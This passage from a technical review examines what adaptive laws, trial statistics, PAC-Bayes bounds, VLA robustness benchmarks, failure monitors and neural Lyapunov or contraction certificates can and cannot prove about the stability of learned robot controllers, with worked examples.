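Another remedy keeps the law unchanged and makes the motion more informative. If the command keeps exciting the machine in enough different ways, the gain converges to its correct value and the loop can tolerate small disturbances. But a robot that is standing still or holding a cup learns very little about itself, and shaking it to learn more is not always acceptable. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960. A controller of an uncertain machine has to probe the machine to learn about it but also be cautious to keep it stable, so too much probing threatens stability and too much caution limits learning.

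NASA returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket but gave the adaptive part much less freedom. A conventional fixed-gain controller provides most of the control. The adaptive part increases the response when the tracking error is excessive and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the adaptive part on an F/A-18 fighter over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

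### Adapting from recent history

Learned policies can adapt without an explicit adaptation law. The best-known method for walking robots is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in *RMA* (2021). Training has two stages, both in simulation with domain randomisation. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a policy that also receives a short code for the simulated robot's true properties, such as its payload, motor strength and ground friction. A real robot cannot measure these properties directly, so the second stage trains another network to estimate the code from the last half second of joint movements and commands. On the real robot, the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the estimated code changes.

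The results were impressive for their time. The four-legged robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass, and it carried a load as heavy as itself. It succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down steps on a hiking trail. But there is no proof, for any range of loads or surfaces, that its state stays bounded.

The slow drift of the Rohrs example can hardly happen inside the estimator, because it forgets everything older than half a second. There is still a second feedback loop, however, since the estimate shapes the motion from which the next estimate comes. Consider a balancing robot that works out its motor strength b from its last step alone and then sets its gain to 1.6/b. It has the true value, b = 1, and leans by 0.05, so it sends the command −0.08. A shove of 0.1 leaves it leaning at 0.12. The robot attributes the whole result to its motor, and gets

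b = (0.12 − 2·0.05)/(−0.08) = −0.25

The estimate of b has the wrong sign, so the next command is +0.77, in the direction of the fall, and the lean jumps to 1.008. The controller can now work out the true b from this larger movement, but if the motor cannot deliver a command above 1, no command can stop the fall. A fixed gain of 1.6 would have reduced the lean from 0.12 to 0.048.

A network trained on 50-step sequences from thousands of varied simulations will probably learn to ignore such weak evidence, but its average reward doesn't show whether it does so in every state.

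### Learned features with an adaptive law

Two other groups kept the adaptive law and used learning for the part that engineers find hard to write down. A drone in wind feels forces that depend on its motion in a complicated way. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, approximate the force as

force ≈ φ(state)·z

Here φ is a neural network whose outputs, called features, are shared by all winds, and z is a short list of coefficients that depend on the wind. A form of meta-learning trains φ on flights in several winds so that adjusting z is enough for a new wind. In flight, the network stays fixed while an adaptive law updates the estimate of z from the tracking error and the error in the predicted force, with leakage at a rate λ.

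Their theorem says that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃·(λ·|z| + |ż|)

where d is the part of the force that the features cannot represent with any coefficients, ε is the measurement noise and ż is the rate at which the right coefficients change. The constants C₁ to C₃ depend on the controller and the machine. This is the same kind of statement as input-to-state stability. The term λ·|z| is the price of leakage, and it remains even with perfect features, perfect sensors and a constant wind. The theorem assumes a bounded desired trajectory and a drone whose equations are known apart from the wind force. The bound is finite only if d, ε, z and ż are themselves bounded.

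The network needed only 12 minutes of flight data, collected in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In a wind tunnel, the drone then flew figures of eight in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, with substantially smaller tracking errors than the conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers in the comparison. The theorem is least informative in these faster winds. It limits the error to a multiple of d, but the training flights do not show how large d is in winds about twice as fast as any in training.

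*Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2021) trains the features to minimize average tracking error in simulations of the whole control loop, including adaptation. A simulated drone moving in a vertical plane tracked its target path better in wind with these features than with features trained to predict forces. If the features can represent the unknown force exactly, the Lyapunov argument for the adaptive law shows that the tracking error goes to zero.

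Training on an average does less harm here than in reinforcement learning because the average only selects the features, and the stability argument comes from the form of the law. Poor features increase the leftover force d, so the drone tracks badly, but as long as d stays bounded, a law with leakage or projection can still keep the error bounded.

### Work since 2025

Neural-Fly adapts only the coefficients that multiply the network's outputs, which limits what it can correct. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2025) updates every layer of the network in flight and still proves stability. It reports 19% to 39% better tracking than a range of classical and learned adaptive controllers on real drones in strong, changing wind.

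*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) extends adaptation without weight updates to a wide range of drones. A separate policy was trained for each of 1,000 simulated drones, and then one network with only 2,084 weights was trained to imitate them all. The network is recurrent, meaning that it passes an internal memory from each step to the next, which lets it adjust to an unfamiliar drone within a fraction of a second. It flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, and these flights are the evidence that it adapts. Because its memory has no fixed length, it lacks the half-second limit that protects Rapid Motor Adaptation from slow drift.

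On the theoretical side, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) returns to the problem that Rohrs and colleagues raised. The controller fits the parameters of a nonlinear model to the data so far and then acts as if the fit were correct. The real machine differs from the model by a term η, which may grow with the recent outputs Y and commands U:

|η| ≤ δ·(1 + |Y| + |U|)

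The theorem guarantees stability as long as δ is below some positive threshold. The model may be a neural network, in which case its error counts as part of η.

This is encouraging for learned models, because the error need not vanish or even stay below a fixed size. However, the threshold depends on the model, the noise and the machine's initial history. A designer has to show that the network's error stays under it in every state the loop can reach, and recorded data can only establish this for the states in the recordings. The theorem also requires the machine to be minimum-phase, which roughly means that holding the output on target does not make any hidden part of the motion diverge. A two-wheeled balancing robot following a position command fails this condition, because it must first roll backwards to lean forwards.

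## What do tests and statistical bounds show about learned policies?

When no theorem applies to a learned policy, its developers rely on trials. Trials can support a precise claim about how often a robot fails, but only under conditions like those tested. Even when the robot never fails in the trials, that claim is weaker than the record suggests.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean trials that a robot with this rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

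(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

| Clean trials | Failure rates they rule out | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | above about 6% | under an hour |
| 300 | above 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | 2 days |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks |

If one trial fails, the last requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Performance level e requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing by testing alone that a robot meets that level would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for one robot.

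Test trials can easily fail to be independent. In the batch of a hundred balancing robots where one has a weak motor, 30,000 trials without a failure on a single good robot would give no information about the bad one. The trials also have to start over after retraining, because the new network is a different policy.

Testers often sample a range of conditions on a grid, such as loads of 0, 1 and 2 kg. In *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish coverage checked on a grid from coverage of the whole continuous range. Establishing coverage of the whole range requires a limit on how fast performance changes between the tested points. Such a limit is hard to get for the balancing robot with the capped motor, because it recovers from a lean of 0.99 but falls from 1.01. Cho, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the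 distance between two conditions is an unreliable guide to how much performance will differ, since performance can be very sensitive to one kind of change and hardly respond to another.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A policy trained on 1,000 objects may have adapted to their peculiarities, so its success on them probably overstates its success on new ones. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC means "probably approximately correct") gives an upper bound on the overstatement. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) applied it to robot policies in *PAC-Bayes Control*.

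Here, "environment" means everything outside the robot that varies from run to run, such as an obstacle course, an object to grasp or a gust. Training and future environments must be drawn independently from the same distribution, but that distribution can be unknown. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the average cost is the failure rate.

The policy itself is random. Before a run, the robot draws the policy's parameters from a distribution P, which training produces. The designer must also fix a starting distribution P₀, the prior, before seeing any of the training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

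C(new) ≤ C(train) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

C(train) is the average cost on the training environments, and C(new) is the expected cost on new ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy from the prior. The penalty is therefore larger for a policy fitted closely to its training environments. The logarithm grows slowly as the designer requires more confidence, and the whole penalty shrinks as N increases.

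For example, with 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 5 and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the logarithm is 8.75 and the penalty is √((5 + 8.75)/2,000) = 0.083. If the measured cost is 0.05, the expected cost on new environments is at most about 0.13.

This version of the bound is convenient for training but rather loose. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a tighter one, (√(C + R) + √R)², which gives 0.10 here. C is the measured cost, and R is the expression under the square root above. Majumdar and colleagues compute their reported bounds with a still tighter inequality, which gives about 0.094 here.

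A designer could instead set aside 1,000 fresh environments only for testing. If the policy failed in 50 of them, the designer could conclude with the same confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.07. PAC-Bayes gives a looser bound, but the designer can use every environment for both training and the guarantee.

The bound is useful only if the divergence is small. At a divergence of 1,000, the penalty in the example would be 0.71. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, kept the divergence small by training a network on demonstrations and then freezing its weights. In their policy for moving objects, the random part was a list of only 5 or 10 numbers that the network takes as an extra input. A VLA model with billions of weights would probably need a similar method.

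### Bounds compared with a real arm

Ren and colleagues tested two manipulation tasks on a Franka Panda arm. They collected 300 simulated demonstrations for each task, trained the network on them, and then adjusted the policy in new simulated environments to minimise the bound. The robot saw no real-world data before the tests. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence:

| Task | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulations | Success on the real arm, three rounds |
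|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80.0%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |

In the easy pushing task, two of the three rounds fell below the guaranteed rate. The three rounds of 15 boxes produced 39 successes in 45 attempts, while a true rate of 88.8% would give about 40, so the shortfall is well within chance. The theorem also didn't cover the real arm, because the real boxes and camera images were not drawn from the simulator's distribution. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics lowered the success rate.

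Majumdar and colleagues flew a small drone among cylindrical obstacles. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result is consistent with the bound, but it is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the scene and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

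### What an average-cost bound leaves out

A guaranteed success rate of 93% permits one failure in every 14 grasps. It doesn't show which mugs the arm will drop, and since the penalty for any run is capped at 1, it doesn't separate gentle failures from violent ones. Such guarantees also cover only runs of a fixed length. The drone's flights lasted 5 seconds, so a policy that always lost control in the sixth second could have had a perfect score.

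The designer can choose a cost closer to what control engineers want. If a run has a cost of 1 whenever the robot leaves a permitted set, the theorem bounds the probability of leaving it during a run. But this probability is still an average over environments, so the robot could leave the set every time in one particular room.

The guarantee also stops holding when the robot moves to environments from a different distribution. Simulation makes it quick to test a policy in many environments. In Majumdar and colleagues' obstacle-avoidance example, a simulated run takes about 0.01 seconds, so 30,000 runs take five minutes, but the resulting guarantee applies only to the simulated courses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that domain randomisation doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Their method uses simulated environments to construct the prior and real ones to obtain the bound.

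Majumdar and colleagues extend the theorem to a new distribution whose divergence from the old one is at most a known B. In their test, they made the obstacles larger, which corresponded to B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the policy succeeded in about 91.8% of runs. In the worst case, a shift of that size could raise a true failure rate from 5% to 16%. They could calculate B because they had defined both distributions themselves, but nobody knows B for a robot that moves from a laboratory to people's kitchens.

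### VLA models under changed conditions

For VLA models, the main evidence is benchmark success before and after somebody changes the conditions. Much of it uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which an arm follows instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. Two of the strongest performers on the original tasks had these success rates, with the drop in percentage points in brackets:

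| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position or field of view | 59.7% (37.4) | 15.8% (78.4) |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% (59.9) | 6.6% (87.6) |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% (15.6) | 61.0% (33.2) |
| Lighting | 85.8% (11.3) | 79.6% (14.6) |
| Background textures | 92.4% (4.7) | 78.5% (15.7) |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% (20.4) | 79.4% (14.8) |
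| Object positions and added objects | 77.1% (20.0) | 70.4% (23.8) |

The starting pose matters most for stability because it is part of the initial state. A controller with a large region of attraction would return to its normal motion from many starting poses, but a policy may not learn to do this if its demonstrations all begin in nearly the same pose.

Altered test conditions lower the success rates of newer models less than they did in the 2025 tests, but the drop is still considerable. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a method that expresses the arm's motions in a frame of reference that depends on what the robot sees, instead of one fixed to the room. Its success rate was 66.0% with altered starting poses and 69.7% with altered cameras, its two weakest categories. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of the standard runs and 80.03% of 10,030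 LIBERO-Plus variants, without additional training on the variants.

A broader benchmark suggests that the remaining weakness depends heavily on the disturbance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven models, including late and lost motor commands. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and in 39.68% to 62.68% of disturbed ones. The best of them, π0.5, fell from 97% to 62.68%. These figures show how much of its normal success rate the average model retained:

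| Disturbance | Share of normal success retained |
|---|---|
| Partly blocked camera view | 32.7% |
| Errors in the measured position of the hand | 39.1% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% |
| Delayed commands | 47.7% |
| Moving objects | 69.7% |
| Lost commands | 70.2% |
| An irrelevant extra object | 78.0% |

Here too, averages obscure large differences between models. Under motion blur, one model retained 68.6% of its success and another 2.3%. Results in mild tests also did not reliably predict results in severe ones. As the blur became stronger, π0.5 retained 67.0%, then 35.6%, then 0.5%, while a model called TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at every strength. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded 95% of the time in normal conditions, but they differed by nearly eight percentage points under disturbance.

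### Failing a task is different from losing stability

These percentages measure how often the robot reaches the goal within the time limit, not whether its motion is stable. A run can succeed even if the arm swings wildly before putting the soup in the basket, and it fails if the arm comes smoothly to rest beside the soup.

Fei and colleagues found that policies can fail without any apparent loss of control. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to repeat the original motion towards the original object. That motion could still be stable, because stability doesn't depend on whether the target is correct. They concluded that the models largely ignored language, but Chen and colleagues found that adding distracting text to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero,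 so the text did affect the motion.

Delayed commands are the disturbance most likely to involve stability. Suppose that each of the balancing robot's commands arrives one step late:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) − K·x(k−1)

A gain of K = 1.6 worked well without the delay, but with the delay it makes the swings grow by about 26% a step. Changing the gain doesn't help, because a gain of 1 or less cannot stop the fall and a larger one makes the swings grow. If the motor has no delay but misses one command in five at random, the lean doubles on the missed steps and shrinks to 40% of its previous size on the others, so it still dies out over time.

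All seven VLA models also coped better with lost commands than with delayed ones. The reasons may differ, because a tabletop arm, unlike the balancing robot, does not fall over without control. The delayed arms may have oscillated, or they may have reached the wrong place without oscillating. To find out, a tester would need to record how far the arm strays after a known push, whether the deviation shrinks, and how hard the arm presses on what it touches. Song and colleagues did something similar when they counted the oscillating and drifting runs in their peg experiment.

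The word "stability" can also mislead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, train VLA models to react less sharply to noise in what they observe, and they prove a theorem that they call a "Robust Stability Guarantee". It limits the expected reward that a policy loses to noise, and sets no limit on the robot's state. In simplified form, the bound is proportional to

H·Lᴴ·(initial imitation error + sensitivity × sensor noise + drift during training + motor noise)

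where H is the number of steps and L limits how much the robot's motion can amplify a small difference in one step. If L is 1.05 and a run lasts 220 steps, Lᴴ is about 46,000. The bound then says very little about a task whose reward is at most 1 per step. It still gives a sensible reason to reduce the policy's sensitivity, which is what the training method does.

### Searching for the worst disturbance

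Random tests rarely include the most harmful sequence of events. For example, the balancing robot with a strong motor (b = 1.8), a gain of 1.6 and no motor limit multiplies its lean by −0.88 at each step. Shoves of 0.1 in random directions produce a typical lean of about 0.21. If the shoves instead change direction in time with the robot's swing, the lean approaches 0.83. It exceeds 0.8 only if at least the last 15 shoves all have this timing, which happens by chance less than once in 16,000 steps.

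An adversarial test searches for such sequences deliberately. Fan Shi and colleagues developed one for four-legged robots in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024). Learned walking controllers had by then crossed rough ground outdoors, and many researchers regarded them as robust. The test applies sequences of small disturbances chosen to make the robot fail. Even state-of-the-art controllers failed badly under some of these sequences, both in simulation and on a real robot. The team then used the attacks to make the original policy more robust.

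An adversarial test that makes a policy fail disproves a claim that the policy is robust to the disturbances used, and it shows engineers a specific failure to repair. Finding no failure proves much less, because a better search might still find one. Adversarial tests also do not estimate how often a robot will fail in normal use, where the disturbances they find may almost never occur.

### Motor commands without bounds checks

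A policy can also command an action that no demonstrator took. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's raw outputs to the motors without checking bounds, and that π0 streams its actions without validating them. LeRobot, a widely used software library for robot learning, includes a component that checks bounds, but a developer can easily leave it out. The robot's joint controllers may still limit speed and torque, but this depends on the robot, so a developer cannot assume it from the policy's software.

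Gupta's experiments used three smaller policies in simulation, not OpenVLA or π0. The three were VQ-BeT, which chooses actions through discrete tokens; a diffusion policy; and ACT, which predicts chunks of actions for a pair of arms. A monitor checked each command against position and speed limits and clipped any that exceeded them. It recorded 772 speed violations for the diffusion policy, 1,847 for VQ-BeT and 4,758 for ACT.

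Clipping lowered task success slightly, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, from 58% to 57% for the diffusion policy, and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops was statistically significant, but ACT was tested in only 50 episodes with the limits and 50 without, too few to rule out a sizeable loss. Its 31 successes in the 50 episodes without the limits give a 95% interval from 48% to 74%.

Gupta then asked which features of the commands distinguish failed episodes from successful ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

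| Feature | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals may indicate oscillation, though a robot that hesitates in front of an object would also produce them. Speed violations predicted failure poorly, so Gupta calls speed monitoring a blind spot. But a speed limit reduces the energy of a collision whether or not the robot completes its task, so the fact that violations don't reliably predict dropped objects is no reason to remove the limit.

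### Did failure monitors warn in time?

A useful warning has to arrive while the robot can still recover. On the balancing robot with the capped motor, an alarm at a lean of 1.01 would correctly identify every fall but come too late to prevent any. Gupta's scores have a similar weakness because they summarise each whole episode after it ends and do not show when a monitor could have raised the alarm.

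Many monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction. The engineer collects scores from successful runs and picks a threshold that a new successful run will rarely exceed. With 99 such runs, for example, a new successful run will exceed the 95th-lowest score at most 5% of the time. The method requires no model of the robot and works with any score. It limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many real failures the monitor will catch. The limit holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, but operators need the monitor most when conditions change. If the 5% applies to each step instead of each run, a 200-step run will have ten false alarms on average.

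Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signs of approaching failure in OpenVLA's internal activity. They blocked part of its camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success from 57 to 17 runs in 100. They recorded one layer's activity at each step and trained simple classifiers to recognise the last 15 to 20 steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the best classifier separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the commands varied when the image changed slightly, did no better than guessing.

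The high score does not show that the classifier can predict new failures. Its training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so it may have recognised familiar episodes. When the researchers shook the camera image instead of blocking it, the score fell to 0.689. The labels are also uncertain, because software marked the moment of failure and nobody checked its output.

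Even with the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, the best classifier raised an average of 3.32 separate false alarms per undisturbed run. Mahato and Ren describe their results as separating the steps in hindsight and do not claim a working early warning. Other monitors have had harder tests. Mahato and Ren cite SAFE, which also uses a VLA model's internal features and which its developers tested on tasks absent from its training data.

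The harm from a false alarm depends on the robot. An arm on a fixed base can usually pause and resume, so three unnecessary warnings per run would mostly waste time. A walking humanoid also risks falling each time it stops unnecessarily.

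## Can a learned controller itself be proved stable?

A learned controller can be proved stable if the network is small and the machine has few state variables and known equations. Researchers have proved stability for networks that balance simulated pendulums and carts. These proofs cover every starting state in a region, which no number of trials can do. A humanoid that uses camera images to walk is far beyond current methods.

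For the balancing robot, one line of algebra showed that V = x² falls at every step. A neural network's formula is too long for such a proof, since each command results from hundreds or thousands of multiplications and thresholds. But Lyapunov's condition concerns only one step at a time, so a computer can check it for a given function V. V is usually a second neural network.

### Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together

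Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a procedure with five steps:

1. They build some requirements into the networks. The controller's output cannot exceed the motor limits, and at the target it is exactly the command that holds the machine still. V always lies between 0 and 1.
2. They simulate short motions and train V to approximate the total future distance from the target, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. V should then approach 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. The controller trains alongside, and the box of training states grows when converging motions pass outside it.
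3. They search for counterexamples. Starting from many random states, the program follows the gradient towards states where V rises instead of falling.
4. They retrain both networks on the counterexamples and repeat the search until it stops finding any.
5. A verifier tries to prove that no counterexamples exist.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods, including the one in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), did not ensure that the machine stays still at the target, so their proofs that it converges to the target were unsound.

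Sampled runs can't replace the last three steps. When Li and colleagues stopped after step 2, their controllers for a cart with a pole and for a planar drone passed every test on sampled runs, but none passed the search for counterexamples. The controllers may still have been stable, since the fault could lie in V.

To pass the final check, the networks must meet two conditions for some pair of levels c₁ < c₂. First, V must fall at every state in the box where it lies between the two levels. In continuous time this means

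∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 whenever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂

where f gives the closed loop's rate of change and ∇V is the gradient of V. Second, wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the box, the motion must point inwards. Every motion that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. This proves that the machine settles near the target, but not that it reaches the target.

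### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

A verifier divides the region into cells and calculates a limit on how much V can change in one step from each cell. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. For the balancing robot with a gain of 1.6 and V = |x|, one cell might contain all leans from 0.5 to 0.6. Then 2x lies between 1.0 and 1.2, and 1.6x lies between 0.8 and 0.96, so the next lean, 2x − 1.6x, is between 0.04 and 0.4. This is below 0.5, the smallest lean in the cell, so V falls throughout the cell.

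For leans from 0.1 to 0.5, the same arithmetic puts the next lean between −0.6 and 0.84. The cell fails, even though the real loop reduces every lean to 40% of its size. The limits are loose because interval arithmetic bounds 2x and 1.6x separately, as if they could come from different leans, so the verifier has to split the cell and try again. In this example, a cell passes only if its upper end is less than 1.3 times its lower end. Covering the leans from 0.01 to 1 takes 18 such cells, and no finite number of them can cover the leans all the way down to zero.

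α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, tracks straight-line bounds instead of fixed numbers, so it would recognise that 2x − 1.6x is 0.4x. It splits cells only where its bounds are still too loose. Li and colleagues extended it to continuous-time systems and compared it with dReal, the solver that many earlier papers used. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test problem, dReal took almost 11 hours and α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds.

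Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use an optimisation solver instead. The solver computes an upper bound on V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) for each cell, and the cell passes if the bound is negative. If any cell fails, the region is not certified and training resumes. The check excludes a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in V becomes too small to verify numerically. They note that it therefore does not establish asymptotic stability.

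Their controllers have only 177 parameters, and the networks for V have 321 to 342. One of the two test machines is a pendulum whose motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it is not hard to control. There, the best type of network certified a region about 2.5 times as large on average as a classical quadratic V. On the other test, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic V certified a region 2.3 times as large as the best network, so a neural V is not always an improvement, even on small problems.

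### Certifying a policy after training

An engineer may already have a good policy from reinforcement learning and want a certificate for it without retraining. Because discounting can make the policy's value function rise along a stable motion, Long and colleagues add a correction to it, which is a second neural network in the nonlinear case. They also relax the requirement that V fall at every step:

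(1/M)·Σ σᵢ·V(x(k+i)) < V(x(k)), summed over i = 1, …, M

The weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1, so if the weighted average of the next M values of V is below the current value, at least one of those M values must be too. The same argument applies from that later state, so V keeps reaching new lows even if it rises in between.

In the discounting example, the optimal policy is stable for every discount factor γ above 1/3, but the earlier one-step test of Postoyan and colleagues proves stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this limit to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3. The remaining gap arises because the test does not use the policy's actual gain. In one dimension, x² is a valid Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable.

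The relaxed condition also helps with swing-up tasks. A pendulum with a weak motor must swing back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top, so a function V that falls at every step is hard to find. Long and colleagues trained certificates for policies from three learning methods on a pendulum (M = 15) and from two on a cart with a pole (M = 20). They left out a policy that failed to stabilise the cart from some starting states. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart.

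Long and colleagues call these policies certified, but they checked only sampled states. By the rule of 3/n, a million samples with no violations are still consistent with violations in about 3 millionths of the sampled space. They also excluded a small ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it.

They did obtain formal proofs when they trained the controller and V together with the weights σᵢ fixed in advance. α,β-CROWN then verified stability for a pendulum, a path-tracking vehicle and a planar drone with six state variables. Averaging over three steps instead of one roughly doubled the pendulum's certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged the other two by only about 10%. It also made verification slower.

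Under the relaxed condition, a motion that starts in the certified region will converge, but it may leave the region on the way. The verifier checks only that the motion stays inside the larger box over the next M steps. If people are standing just outside the certified region, the engineer needs a separate proof of forward invariance, which means that a motion starting in the region never leaves it.

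### Training for contraction

Song and colleagues used a constraint based on contraction to keep their peg policy from oscillating. Contraction means that any two motions of the loop converge. If two balancing robots with a gain of 1.6 and no motor limit start out leaning by 0.5 and 0.3, the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, then to 0.032. Contraction suits robots that follow a changing path because its definition does not involve a fixed target. For a nonlinear machine, the designer usually has to measure distance differently in different states, using a matrix M(x) that a neural network can learn.

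Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, include the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so training ends only when the whole region passes. They use a simulated drone with ten state variables. The controller and M(x) are each networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 3,000 weights. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

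The certified region is large, including positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. But contraction in a region does not keep the drone inside it, and some simulated motions left the region before returning. The tracking theorem therefore covers only starts close enough to the planned path. If the plan is to hover level at the centre, the theorem's simplest version, with the constants that Harapanahalli and colleagues chose, covers starting positions that are off by at most about 5.5 centimetres, provided everything else matches the plan. A sharper calculation may cover larger errors, but it requires finding shortest paths under the learned measure of distance, which is difficult. The proof also sets no limit on the controller's commands.

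Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, apply contraction to a much harder machine, a four-legged robot. They train the policy by PPO in simulation. A second network learns M(x) from the simulator's full state, and the size of the tracking error e is measured by

V = eᵀ·M(x)·e

The training loss includes a penalty whenever V falls more slowly than a chosen rate α at a sampled state. The policy uses only the robot's own sensors, and the real robot does not need M(x).

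ContractionPPO is meant to certify that the simulated robot's motions converge exponentially, as long as they stay within the states explored in training. Zinage and colleagues assume that the motions stay within those states and that the equations of motion are smooth, but foot contacts violate the smoothness assumption.

A low penalty at sampled states does not prove convergence at the states in between. A theorem in ContractionPPO is meant to close this gap by limiting how steeply the two networks can change, but it appears to contain a sign error. Under the theorem, the loop contracts if α is larger than a sum of non-negative constants. But α is the required speed of convergence, so a larger α makes the condition harder to meet. For the uncontrolled machine ẋ = x, whose motions separate exponentially, the sum is 2 when M = 1, so the theorem would certify contraction for α = 3. The proof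 adds α in one line and subtracts it in the next bound. With the sign corrected, the bound can never be negative, so it cannot certify any policy. ContractionPPO is therefore better evidence about the training penalty than about a stability certificate.

The experimental results are impressive. A real Unitree Go1 performed a handstand on a moving platform and stayed within a 0.8-metre-radius circle. Robots running policies from plain PPO, Rapid Motor Adaptation or TumblerNet drifted out of the circle. The Go1 also stayed inside in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which its training had not included. A Booster T1 humanoid trained with the same method kept its balance on a moving platform.

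Zinage and colleagues list failure rates of 0% for their method, 20% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 99% for PPO over 2,500 test episodes, which were presumably simulated. Their text instead gives 10%, 38% and 89%. Even if 0% is correct, it supports only the statistical claim that the failure rate is below about 0.12% in conditions like those of the test. They report no success rate for the hardware runs.

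### How large the verified systems are

The formal results cover far smaller systems than the experiments do:

| Machine | State variables | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and similar (Li and colleagues) | 2 | Settles near the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pendulum, path tracking (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | V falls except very near the target | 3 to 4 minutes, with training |
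| Cart with a pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Settles near the target | 21 hours |
| Planar drone (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Never leaves one particular set | 58 hours |
| Drone (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Contraction, but may leave the region | 11 minutes, with training |
| Drone (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof | – |

For the planar drone, Li and colleagues verified only that V decreases within a thin band of states, where its value is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that no motion can cross the band outwards, but not that the drone settles. For the drone with 12 state variables, more than one million sampled motions all converged, but longer searches often still found states where V violated the conditions.

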